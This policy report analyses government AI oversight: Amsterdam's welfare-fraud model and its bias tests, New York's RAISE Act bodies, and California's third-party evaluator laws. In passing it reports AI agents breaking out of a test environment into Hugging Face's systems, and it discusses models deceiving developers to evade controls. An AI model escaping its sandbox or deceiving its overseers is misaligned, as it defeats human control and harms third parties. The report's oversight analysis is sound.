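But the department couldn't find missing systems by interviewing only the agencies that reported some. It could only remove systems that didn't belong on the list. Of the 175 agencies that returned surveys, about 165 reported nothing, and the department apparently took their word for it. It could have searched purchasing records, as New York Focus did to find Dataminr, or visited a random sample of the agencies that reported nothing.

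The entries include little information about how well the systems work, and none includes an error rate. The corrections department cites validation studies by outside researchers, and the cannabis regulator compared its system with staff inspectors on hundreds of images and found "very comparable results". The employment agency says it would analyze any bias it detected, but doesn't describe a test that would detect it. The university acknowledges that outside studies have found Turnitin wrongly flagging essays, especially those by non-native English writers, but lists no accuracy test of its own.

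That matters most where people have trouble contesting a score. Prisoners with the highest score on the Static Risk Assessment can't join the state's community reentry programs. Someone who wants to appeal an automated score has to contact the county that reported their criminal record, because the corrections department can't change it.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can pass it to an investigator. Investigators may request bank records, summon applicants to city hall or visit their homes unannounced. Investigators find nothing wrong in more than half of these cases, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

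In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to take over the caseworker's first screening. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of those cases. It projected that the model would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection. Officials knew that a national algorithm had contributed to false accusations of childcare benefit fraud against nearly 35,000 parents, a scandal that brought down the Dutch government in 2021.

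The city chose a type of model that lets staff see how each characteristic affects a person's score. Smart Check used 15 characteristics, including assets, previous benefits and the number of addresses on file. The city excluded gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them, such as postal codes. It trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. If an application scored above 0.56, the model flagged it for investigation.

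The city tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Human experts then reinvestigated the applications the model flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the original model's results by citizenship.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
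| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of applicants with nothing to investigate who were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse by the top three measures, but a flag was more likely to be wrong if the applicant was Dutch. The city chose to equalize the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

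That choice can widen the gap between the groups in the share of flags that are wrong. Multiplying that share by the share of applicants flagged gives the share of applicants wrongly flagged. Suppose the city got the wrongly flagged share to 15% in both groups while still flagging 34.6% of Dutch and 53.0% of non-Dutch applicants. Then 43% of the flags on Dutch applicants would be wrong, compared with 28% of those on non-Dutch applicants, and the gap would grow from 6 percentage points to 15. A model can satisfy all these definitions of fairness at once only in special cases, so someone has to decide which matters most.

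The city also measured its caseworkers' bias, which governments rarely do before introducing a model. The caseworkers erred in the opposite direction and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

### Reweighting the training data

The original model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The city tried to fix this by giving some past cases more influence when it retrained the model.

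Imagine training data with equal numbers of Western and non-Western applicants, in which 50% of the Western cases and 60% of the non-Western cases deserved investigation. To make both groups look like the overall average of 55%, the city could use these weights:

| Past case | Western | Non-Western |
|---|---|---|
| Deserved investigation | 0.55 / 0.50 = 1.10 | 0.55 / 0.60 = 0.92 |
| Didn't deserve it | 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.90 | 0.45 / 0.40 = 1.13 |

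The retrained model then has less reason to treat characteristics that are common among non-Western applicants as signs of trouble.

In the city's tests, this made Western and non-Western applicants almost equally likely to be wrongly flagged, and the model seemed about 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But men were still more likely than women to be wrongly flagged, and Lighthouse found that the gap between full-time parents and other applicants had widened. The city hadn't checked for bias against parents.

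### The live pilot

In 2023 the city piloted the model on nearly 1,600 new applications, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation. The pilot lasted between three and five months in the spring and summer; sources differ on the dates.

The bias reversed, with women now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. The model also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and according to Lighthouse it was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation.

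The extra investigations probably resulted from the training data. More than half of the training cases deserved investigation, but caseworkers had been flagging only about 7% of people, so the model greatly overestimated how many people deserved investigation. Raising the threshold would have reduced the number of flags. The change in bias is harder to explain, and some of it may have been due to chance.

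Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women. The significance test used earlier for a hiring tool gives a *z* of about 1.4, which means chance would produce a gap this large about one time in six. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of this size, the city would need about 6,400 applications. That would take another 9 to 15 months at the pilot's pace, and Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, wanted about 12.

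The city's account on openresearch.amsterdam is more favorable to the model. It says that Smart Check appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse's account is probably more reliable because it is more detailed and uses totals the city supplied, although the city couldn't exactly reproduce some of its earlier results. Lighthouse also notes that the model replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city couldn't directly compare the two on the same applications.

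### The decision to stop

The Participation Council, an advisory group of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates, had wanted to stop much earlier. It heard about the plan in late 2021 and called for an end to it in March 2022. "We distrusted it from the start," said Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member. Members argued that using age as a risk factor was discriminatory, and that processing so much personal data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city removed age and some other variables but carried on.

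De Koning thought there was "too much emotion" in the group for it to agree. But Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, objected on technical grounds. Reweighting by nationality could still leave the model unfair to migrant women, for example, and bias would be harder to detect in smaller subgroups.

The proportionality argument is weaker because caseworkers already read every application. The model added a new way of choosing whom to investigate, but investigations were already taking place.

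In October 2023 Amsterdam replied to a report by the local audit office, which had examined three of the city's algorithms and judged that the city's controls paid enough attention to 49 of 61 risks. The auditors also urged the city's executive to discuss with the council how certain the city should be that an algorithm isn't biased. The executive agreed, according to Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023).

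Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the Smart Check pilot the next month because the city couldn't be sure of preventing discrimination. The council backed him the following April. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser and former fraud investigator who had supported the project, said the city would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again.

After stopping, the city went back to caseworkers whose decisions it had already found to be biased, and it has repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, found this hard to accept. Van der Vliet agreed that the old process was discriminatory but thought the city should have worked on other problems, such as benefits that didn't keep up with the cost of living.

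### Why Amsterdam got an answer

| | New York State audit | California's second inventory | Amsterdam's Smart Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who did the work | Comptroller's auditors | Technology department and agencies' IT chiefs | City data scientists and fraud investigators |
| Kind of work | Document review | Document review | Outcome testing |
| Evidence | Policies, contracts and records at four agencies | Surveys from 175 agencies and some interviews | Past applications and nearly 1,600 live ones |
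| Cost | Hard to find | Hard to find | About €535,000 |
| Result | Missing controls and records | Six systems in use, no error rates | Error rates by group, and a decision to stop |

Staff numbers are hard to find for all three. Amsterdam's cost figure includes €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte and €500,000 for everything else, which is a rough estimate because existing teams did the work. The total would pay for about three person-years of an AI evaluator's time, at the salary and overheads assumed earlier. It also covers building the model, so a state that only wanted to test a system it already had could probably spend much less.

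Money is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the difference. Amsterdam had a decision to make, and it had said in advance that the model must treat groups fairly and do better than caseworkers, so someone had to find out whether it did. New York and California asked agencies which systems they had, which agencies can answer without measuring anything.

Amsterdam's investigators also looked into flagged cases, so the city knew the results and could compare them by gender and nationality. New York's corrections department threw away the equivalent information about its voice software. California's employment agency, by contrast, says it tracks false positives and how cases end. If it also has the claimants' characteristics, it could compare error rates between groups without seeing Thomson Reuters' code. To learn what the software misses, it would also have to investigate a random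 sample of claims the software rated safe.

Because Amsterdam built its model itself, the city could also retrain it and share versions with journalists, who found the bias against parents that the city had missed. A government that buys software has full access to it only if the contract grants it. Most of the systems in California's inventory belong to vendors, and New York's Office for the Aging doesn't own the data from its companion robots.

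A good reviewer with only the documents would probably have approved Smart Check, as the city's data protection officer, its personal data commission and Deloitte all did. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, which describes the project as it stood before the pilot's results, lists several impact assessments and states that the model treated most groups more equally than the existing process and was better at choosing whom to investigate. The city's test results supported both claims, but neither proved true for new applications.

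## New York State's AI office and university testing center

Amsterdam could test its welfare model thoroughly because the city owned it. New York State has the harder job of overseeing frontier models owned by private companies. In 2026 it created an oversight office, a university research center and an enforcement unit, the most direct attempt by a US state to build evaluation capacity for frontier AI. But the scientists who could test these models have no legal right to access them before release.

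### What the RAISE Act requires

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 after she and legislators agreed to amend it. According to the law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The amendments, which she signed on March 27, 2026, bring the act close to California's SB 53. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

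The amended text, from the New York State Senate, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A supercomputer doing a billion billion operations a second would need about three years to do that many. Any company that trains such a model is a frontier developer, and it is a "large" one if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Companies that only use or build on someone else's model have no duties under the act.

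| Duty | Who has it | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency report | All frontier developers | Publish basic facts about each new model; large developers add summaries of their risk assessments |
| Incident report | All frontier developers | Tell the state about a critical safety incident within 72 hours |
| Safety framework | Large developers | Publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and review it every year |
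| Internal-use summary | Large developers | Every three months, summarize any assessment of the risks from using their own models internally |
| Registration | Large developers | File a disclosure statement every two years and pay a share of the state's costs |

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. Each large developer sets its own thresholds for when a model's abilities could pose such a risk. The state can penalize a developer for breaking its own framework, so a developer that commits to less in its framework has less to comply with.

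The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), stealing them, or losing control of the model, but only if someone dies or is injured. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

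StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a swarm of AI agents broke out of an internal test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a machine-learning platform. If nobody was hurt and the damage was well below $1 billion, the developer would have had to report this only if the agents had deceived it, and the law excludes deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it. Someone with technical knowledge would have to read the agents' logs to decide whether the incident had to be reported.

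The attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Both figures are maximums under the statute, although DWT describes the fines as starting at $1 million. For the smallest company that counts as a large developer, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. A startup that has spent $2 billion on training but has no revenue must report incidents, but these penalties don't apply to it.

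### How much reading the law creates

Developers publish much of what they write under the act on their own websites. They send the state incident reports, internal-use summaries and registrations. The state office must review the incident reports, but the law doesn't explicitly require it to review developers' frameworks.

If the office reads everything anyway, the workload is modest. Suppose five large developers each release a new model every three months. In a year they would produce five frameworks, 20 transparency reports and 20 internal-use summaries. If each document takes a week to review, that is 45 weeks of work, or about one full-time reviewer. The state would want at least two, because an incident could happen while one was on vacation. Two reviewers would cost each developer about $112,000 a year if the office's operating cost per post matched that of California's air regulator.

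The reviewers would need to know what the documents leave out. Suppose a developer's framework commits it to extra safeguards for any model that can complete a certain cyberattack, and a new model succeeds in 5% of its attempts. If the developer runs the test 10 times, the chance that the model fails every time is 0.95^10, or about 60%. With 60 attempts, the chance falls to about 5%. If every attempt failed, the developer could truthfully report that the model never completed the attack, whether it ran the test 10 times or 60.

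The law requires only a summary of results, which doesn't have to include the number of attempts. But the office can add reporting requirements through its own rules. DWT notes that California's SB 53 doesn't give its agency such broad power. If the office required developers to report how many attempts they made, which tools they used and which version of the model they tested, the reports would be much more useful and developers would have almost no extra work.

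Developers can also redact their published documents to protect trade secrets or security. They must keep the full text for five years, but the law doesn't explicitly allow the office to read it.

### The oversight office and its first employee

In January 2026 Hochul proposed an Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) within the Department of Financial Services, according to Bloomberg Government's *Gov. Hochul Unveils New AI Watchdog Agency as NY Tech Laws Mount* (2026). The department regulates banks and insurers. The amended act sets the office's legal duties and has it report to the department's superintendent.

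DIGIT got its first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, on September 21, just over three months before the law was due to take effect. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported that Gilman is a technology lawyer who teaches compliance at Fordham Law. He previously ran compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company. His skills are useful for writing regulations and setting up a registration system, the office's first tasks, but less useful for judging whether a developer tested its model thoroughly enough.

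It is unclear what DIGIT's budget and planned headcount are, how many people it has hired since then, what it pays them, or whether any of them have tested a frontier model. If the state had advertised for an engineer on the day it announced Gilman's job and hired as quickly as Vermont's IT agency does, it would have filled the post in mid-December. If hiring took the eight months assumed earlier for a specialist, the state would have filled it in late May 2027.

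Funding should be less of an obstacle for DIGIT than for most new state units, because the law makes large developers cover all the direct and indirect costs of administering it. The department divides these costs among the developers in "pro rata shares", but the law doesn't say what the shares should be proportional to. Equal shares would be hardest on the smallest companies. Shares based on revenue would be fairer, but the office could then depend on one or two companies for most of its income.

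A developer can't save money by refusing to register, because after a hearing the office can charge it $1,000 a day plus the fees it owes.

### Is a financial regulator the right home?

The best argument for using the Department of Financial Services is its experience with similar work. DWT says the department has been a leader in cybersecurity regulation for almost a decade. Its cybersecurity rules require banks and insurers to report certain incidents within 72 hours. As the state's insurance regulator, it also handles confidential filings about statistical models. A new agency would have to create procedures for handling such reports and filings while AI developers were already sending it reports.

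Financial regulators can also share information across state lines. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests using an existing financial-regulatory platform to share confidential AI safety reports between states. Smaller states would get information they couldn't easily collect themselves, though they would still need someone who could understand it.

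However, DIGIT lacks a financial regulator's strongest power, which is the threat of revoking a bank's license to operate. A large AI developer only has to file a statement and pay its share. The RAISE Act doesn't let DIGIT reject a safety framework or stop a model's release because its risks are too high.

The department's habits could also be a problem. Compliance examiners are good at checking whether a company followed its written procedures, but a developer can follow its procedures and still miss a dangerous ability in its model because its test was too easy. A small AI unit might also get little attention in a department that has to deal with failing insurers, much as Michigan's dam inspectors did in an environmental agency.

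The state's technology office, the obvious alternative, couldn't produce a convincing list of the AI that state agencies use. The financial regulator was probably the better choice for reading reports and writing rules, but it would have to hire a different kind of employee to do more.

### The research center at Binghamton

New York has found its technical experts in universities. In January 2026, the State University of New York announced a $30 million gift for an AI research center at its Binghamton campus (SUNY, 2026). Tom Secunda, a Binghamton graduate who co-founded the financial data company Bloomberg, led the donors. The state added $25 million. The center officially launched on November 10 as the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research.

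More than 80 scientists will take part, but they will stay at their home institutions, according to *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University* (2026). The interim directors already have demanding jobs: Greg Morrisett is the dean of Cornell Tech, and Jeannette Wing runs research at Columbia University. The state also plans to recruit researchers nationally.

Hell Gate's *Can New York Rein in AI and Profit From It, Too?* (2026) says that the center will "employ" about 80 scientists, but the share of their time that the center pays for is much more informative than their number. If they all worked full-time, the center would be nearly as large as Britain's AI Security Institute, but if each spends one day a week on the center's work, they are equivalent to 16 full-time employees.

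The network avoids some of the hiring problems that other state agencies face. The state doesn't have to match AI companies' salaries or invent a civil-service classification, and the scientists don't have to move to Binghamton. Someone who wouldn't leave a tenured job for a state office might happily test models one day a week.

The planned research covers most of what an evaluator would want to know. Morrisett's examples included stopping AI agents from escaping their test environments and finding better ways to evaluate companies' safeguards. Wing wants methods to detect when swarms of agents are about to do harm and to prevent it. Other topics include hardware security, biosecurity and mathematical proofs that a system behaves as intended. Researchers will also study whether people can manipulate AI systems and whether the systems compromise privacy, according to CBS News' *Gov. Hochul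 establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (2026).

Some of the center's work is further from frontier testing. Binghamton University's description of the center mentions research on reducing clickbait and on building robots to help visually impaired people. These may be good projects, but they wouldn't help DIGIT assess a developer's risk report.

Routine testing also fits poorly into an academic career. A professor can publish a new method for detecting hidden abilities in a model, but not the results of repeating the same test on each new model. The center would need permanent engineers to run the tests that professors design.

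### What Empire AI adds

The center will use Empire AI, a $500 million public-private project that gives researchers in New York access to advanced computing. Its computers are at the University at Buffalo. SUNY lists seven founding members, including Columbia, Cornell, New York University and SUNY. Hochul has proposed an expansion, Empire AI Beta, with 11 times the project's former performance.

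This computing power is most useful for models whose developers publish the weights. Researchers can run such a model on their own machines, remove its safeguards, study its internal workings and repeat a test thousands of times. When a developer keeps the weights secret, the model runs on the developer's computers, and outsiders can only send it prompts and read the answers.

Empire AI can still help with secret models, for example by running the simulated networks that testers ask a model to attack. But more computers in Buffalo won't give the center versions of these models without safeguards, or any version before release. The center will presumably have to share the machines with researchers in medicine, climate science and other fields.

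### Access to models and use of the results

The RAISE Act doesn't mention the center or give anyone a right to test a model. DIGIT might try to require access through its rulemaking power, but the statute refers to additional "reporting or publication requirements for information". A developer would have a good argument that letting state scientists experiment on an unreleased model goes beyond that.

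The center will therefore have to test public versions of models or persuade developers to give it more access. Britain's institute also relies on voluntary access, but it has the backing of a national government and a record of finding safety gaps. A new university network would have to earn similar trust, and developers might rather deal with a few national institutes than with a growing number of state ones.

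The law also doesn't require DIGIT to use the center's findings. Hell Gate reports that the center's researchers will assess companies' safety frameworks, but Slashdot's *New York Launches Nation's First State AI Testing Program* (2026), quoting Politico, says that Hochul's office "hopes" they will. *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University* describes the center as working with DIGIT at the state's request, so cooperation seems optional.

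The researchers can start reading the published frameworks in January, since those are open to anyone. The confidential reports are harder to share because DIGIT must limit access to the internal-use summaries to authorized personnel, though it may send them to "other governmental entities". Binghamton is a state university, but Columbia is private, as are many of the other participating scientists' institutions. The state may need a contract that designates selected researchers as authorized personnel and sets rules on confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Otherwise, one of the center's directors might not be allowed to read the reports for which expert review matters most.

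### When the gift runs out

The center's $55 million is a large sum for a state research project but small compared with the cost of a national institute. The British institute spends that much in seven and a half months. At the $196,000 a year per person assumed earlier, the money would pay 80 full-time people for three and a half years. If the center paid for only one day a week of their time, the money would last more than 17 years, not counting the cost of equipment and students.

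SUNY calls the gift "seed funding", which suggests that other money should follow, but its source is unclear. The state is also providing operating and capital support, but future legislatures could reduce it. If the university instead invested the $30 million and spent 4% of it each year, it would have $1.2 million a year, enough to employ about six people.

Developers' payments under the RAISE Act could cover part of the cost. If DIGIT hired the center to review frameworks and incident reports, it could reasonably count the contract as a cost of administering the law. Charging developers for independent model tests would be riskier, because the law doesn't require the state to run any.

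The center does have one financial advantage over DIGIT, because its funding doesn't depend on the RAISE Act. DWT thinks the act could be a prime target for federal efforts to stop states regulating AI. If Congress or a court blocked it, DIGIT would lose both its duty and the payments that fund it. The center could carry on, because a state doesn't need regulatory power to pay professors to do research.

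### The attorney general's enforcement unit

On November 17, Attorney General Letitia James announced an AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency Unit, or ASSET. It will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act and provide technical expertise for investigations across the attorney general's office, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). The unit's head, Cristy Phillips, was previously special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division. The number of technologists in the unit is unclear.

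ASSET is also responsible for consumer privacy, cybersecurity, online scams, chatbots that talk to suicidal users, and AI-generated intimate images. Cases with identifiable victims may come first, as at New York City's consumer agency.

Still, the attorney general, unlike the center, can subpoena a company's internal records in an investigation, including the raw results behind a published summary. The office had already publicized an online portal for whistleblowers at technology companies in September, Spangler reported, so it may hear about problems that never appear in an official report.

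The center and ASSET could work together as West Virginia University and California's air regulator did in the Volkswagen case. For example, a developer might report that its public model doesn't give expert help with a biological weapon, and the center's tests might find that it does. ASSET could then demand the developer's records and sue over a materially misleading statement.

The developer would have a defense if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable at the time. ASSET would need an expert who could explain to a court why the original test was inadequate. Unlike California in the Volkswagen case, New York could seek only a fine, which would be too small to matter much to a frontier developer.

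### State-licensed examiners

At the end of October 2026, State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced a bill, the RAISE Act 2.0, that would give the state more power. StateScoop reports that it would cover frontier developers that have spent more than $1 billion on development over three years, even if they have no products to sell.

These companies would have to let state-licensed independent examiners evaluate their safety practices and risk assessments. They would also report every three months on how much of their AI research is automated. DIGIT could limit the computing power they use to train models and automate research if necessary to reduce catastrophic risks. The attorney general could ask a court to halt dangerous activities or restrict a model in New York.

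Ben Snyder of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, argues that examiners need the same technical background as the companies' researchers because companies could otherwise easily outmaneuver them. He points out that the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident had limited information and only a few days. This is a fair criticism of the current law, which makes developers disclose how much they used outside evaluators but doesn't give those evaluators any right to information.

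Licensing would move much of the testing to private examiners, as California's system of private evaluators aims to do. DIGIT would still have to decide which examiners are competent. A law degree and a clean disciplinary record wouldn't show that someone can design a good test for cyberattacks. The state could ask applicants to evaluate a model with known weaknesses and see how many they find, but someone would have to build that model and grade the results. The Binghamton center would be well suited to this, provided its scientists didn't also work as examiners.

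The power to limit computing would be even harder to use. Before telling a company to train a smaller model, DIGIT would have to predict what the larger one might do. The company would probably challenge the order in court with its own researchers as witnesses, and the state would need experts who could answer them. With a few dozen documents to review each year, DIGIT could manage the current law with two good technical reviewers, but it would need a much larger team or reliable access to the center to use this power responsibly.

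The bill might also make hiring easier, because few capable testers want a career in checking companies' paperwork. But it hasn't passed, and the state can't sensibly wait for it before hiring anyone.

### Where the gaps are

| Body | Kind of evaluation work | Technical staff | Source of money | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIGIT | Document review | First full-time hire was a lawyer; later hires unclear | Large developers | Published documents and required reports |
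| Binghamton center | Model testing and research on test methods | More than 80 scientists, based at their own institutions | $30 million gift, $25 million of public money and other state support | Public models, or whatever developers allow |
| ASSET | Document review during investigations | Unclear | Attorney general's office | Company records, by subpoena |
| Licensed examiners, if the bill passes | Probably audit checking and some model testing | None yet | Unclear | Would depend on the final law |

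A large developer must say how much it used outside evaluators, but nobody in this arrangement has a clear duty to check the quality of the evaluators' work. DIGIT could fill much of this gap by requiring developers to submit the evaluators' full reports and paying the center to review them.

None of the bodies tests outcomes under the RAISE Act, because the act is about catastrophes. If an employer uses a frontier model to sort job applications, the developer may have to report on the model's ability to help with weapons, but not on whether it rejects more women than men. That question falls under discrimination law and New York City's flawed bias-audit rule.

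Above all, New York lacks a firm connection between the center's scientists and the officials with legal powers. A written agreement could reserve a fixed number of the scientists' days for DIGIT and ASSET, give the scientists access to confidential reports, and require a public reply to their findings. DIGIT would also need at least one experienced tester of its own who can question those findings, just as a state using shared insurance reviewers needs someone who can question their reports.

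The law doesn't require DIGIT to publish its first annual report until 2028, and the report's information about incidents will be anonymous and combined across companies. Unless the center publishes its own results, New Yorkers may wait at least a year to learn whether anyone in the state has found a problem that a developer missed.

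## California and Illinois: relying on private evaluators

New York hopes university scientists will help it oversee frontier models. California and Illinois want private organizations to do the evaluating, so the state would need only enough staff to choose or supervise them. So far each state has only part of a working system. Illinois requires large developers to hire an auditor every year, but it doesn't appear to decide who is qualified. California will decide which evaluators are qualified, but hiring one is voluntary.

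### Who reads California's reports

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the California Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster-response agency, within 15 days, compared with 72 hours under New York's RAISE Act.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that because companies know the most about their own models, the law relies on them to design safety practices and disclose the evidence, while officials check their claims. A group of experts convened by Governor Gavin Newsom had proposed this approach in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025).

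California has trusted AI developers more than it has checked them. An early version of SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an outside auditor every year and send the results to the attorney general, but the final law left this out, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). Mission Local reported that state officials acknowledged the limits of the current rules at an August 2026 hearing on the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

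It is hard to find out how many people at the Office of Emergency Services read the reports. The office has hired at least one specialist, Michael Chen, who worked on *Trust but Verify* at the University of Oxford. But California is trying to hire from the same small group of people as the companies it oversees. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of Chen's co-authors, is now Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, and Dean Ball, who advised on the paper, has gone to OpenAI.

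### What SB 813 and AB 1405 do

Governor Newsom signed two laws on private evaluators on September 9, 2026, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). Under SB 813, California will designate private bodies, called independent verification organizations (IVOs), to assess AI systems. The Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028, to write the criteria and the application process. The agency includes the Department of Technology, which at first reported that California used no high-risk AI.

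GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires applicants to describe their qualifications and the benchmarks and methods they propose. The agency must consider, at a minimum, whether an applicant can assess risks, employs people with "sufficient technical expertise", manages conflicts of interest and is independent of the company it assesses. An IVO may take payment from that company at market rates, as voting-machine laboratories do, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending an IVO, for example over misrepresentations or poor cybersecurity.

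AB 1405 covers anyone who audits whether a company's controls for an AI system meet state law. From January 1, 2029, these auditors must register with the Government Operations Agency, according to the digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). They will pay an annual fee and show their registration number in advertisements. An organization that only tests what a model can do may not need to register, since such testing isn't an audit of compliance.

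Registered auditors can't seek or accept a job with a company while auditing it, and can't audit a company if they have an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. An earlier version of the bill banned them from working for the company for 12 months before or after the audit. Under the final law, an auditor could apparently start negotiating for a job with the company as soon as the audit ends. Licensed accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from some of the independence and reporting rules, because the state's Board of Accountancy already regulates them. Their training covers evidence and conflicts of interest, but few would know how to test a chatbot's safeguards.

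Under SB 813, no company has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit as a condition of developing or using AI in California. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit done to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

The state will also learn little from the evaluations. An IVO's annual report must cover its methods and any changes to its governance, funding or application, but not what it found. Under AB 1405, auditors give their reports to the companies they examine. The Government Operations Agency could therefore designate an evaluator and never see one of its evaluations, unless it opened an investigation. AB 1405 lets the public report misconduct by auditors, but complaints may be as rare as they were under New York City's hiring-tool law.

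### How SB 813 changed

SB 813 began as a much more ambitious bill. The table shows how the bill changed, based on the digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) and the committee's analysis.

| Version | Who would designate evaluators | Why a developer might want one | Could the state charge fees? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Attorney general | Courts would presume it had taken reasonable care | Yes |
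| January 2026 | A new AI commission | Certification | Yes |
| June 2026 | A state agency, using the commission's criteria | Proof that it exceeded the state's minimum standards | No |
| Signed, September 2026 | Government Operations Agency | The audit is relevant in court | No |

The 2025 version gave developers a strong reason to take part. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have assumed that the developer had been careful unless the injured person proved otherwise. This would have made it harder for someone harmed by a badly certified model to win their case. By early 2026 this presumption was gone.

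The last major cuts came on August 24, 2026. Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group, welcomed amendments that removed the commission and its standards and made clear that developers didn't have to use an IVO. The commission would have written a minimum standard for compliance with state law and an advanced one for companies that did substantially better. Without these standards, the state will judge the evaluators without telling them how safe a model has to be.

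In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have created a state Board of Frontier Models, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53*. A proposed ballot initiative would also create an independent state commission to regulate frontier companies, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *Fiscal impact estimate report* (2026).

### What the laws might cost

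The only dollar estimate for AB 1405 seems to be for the bill's July 2025 version. The Government Operations Agency expected to spend $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). The money was for building and maintaining an online system for registration and complaints, and for staff to run the program. The estimate didn't include the number of staff. At the operating cost per post of California's air regulator, the full amount would pay for 18 to 36 posts, but some of it was for software.

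This is expensive for a registry. The lower figure would nearly pay for two of the ten-person evaluation units described earlier. If 50 auditors registered and their fees had to cover the whole cost, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year. A large accounting firm could afford that, but the fee would drive away the small nonprofits that know the most about testing frontier models.

There is no useful cost estimate for SB 813. In January 2026, the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) reported "unknown, potentially significant" costs for the Department of Justice to designate evaluators, and for the courts, where staff cost about $10,500 for an eight-hour day. It did not estimate the number of positions. By then, amendments had removed the attorney general's role in designating evaluators and the presumption that was expected to lead to court cases. The final law provides no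 money, and AB 1405's fees can pay only for administering AB 1405.

### The governor's order

Newsom soon decided the new laws were too slow. His *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on September 18, requires the Government Operations Agency to finish the IVO criteria by May 1, 2027, eight months early, and to set up the auditor registry by December 1, 2027, 13 months early.

If the agency had advertised for a specialist on the day of the order, and hiring took the eight months assumed earlier, that person would have started in mid-May, after the first deadline. The agency will therefore have to write the criteria with existing staff, consultants and the working groups that SB 813 requires. These groups must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Their members should know the subject well, but an agency without its own expert would have trouble noticing when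 an engineer's advice favored their employer.

Both deadlines also fall after Newsom leaves office in January 2027. His successor, Xavier Becerra, could relax them, but the dates in the statutes would still apply.

The order also asked for recommendations by November 16, 2026, on four possible changes to state law:

- making large developers host IVOs in their labs for regular audits and evaluations
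- having someone independent verify developers' frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with an IVO checking that it works
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to cover more cases where developers lose control of a model

*Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (Governor of California, 2026) named four outside advisers on September 23, less than eight weeks before the deadline: Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer, and the professors Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. All four know technology policy well, but their official biographies don't mention professional experience testing frontier models. The governor's office said the advisers would also consult technical researchers.

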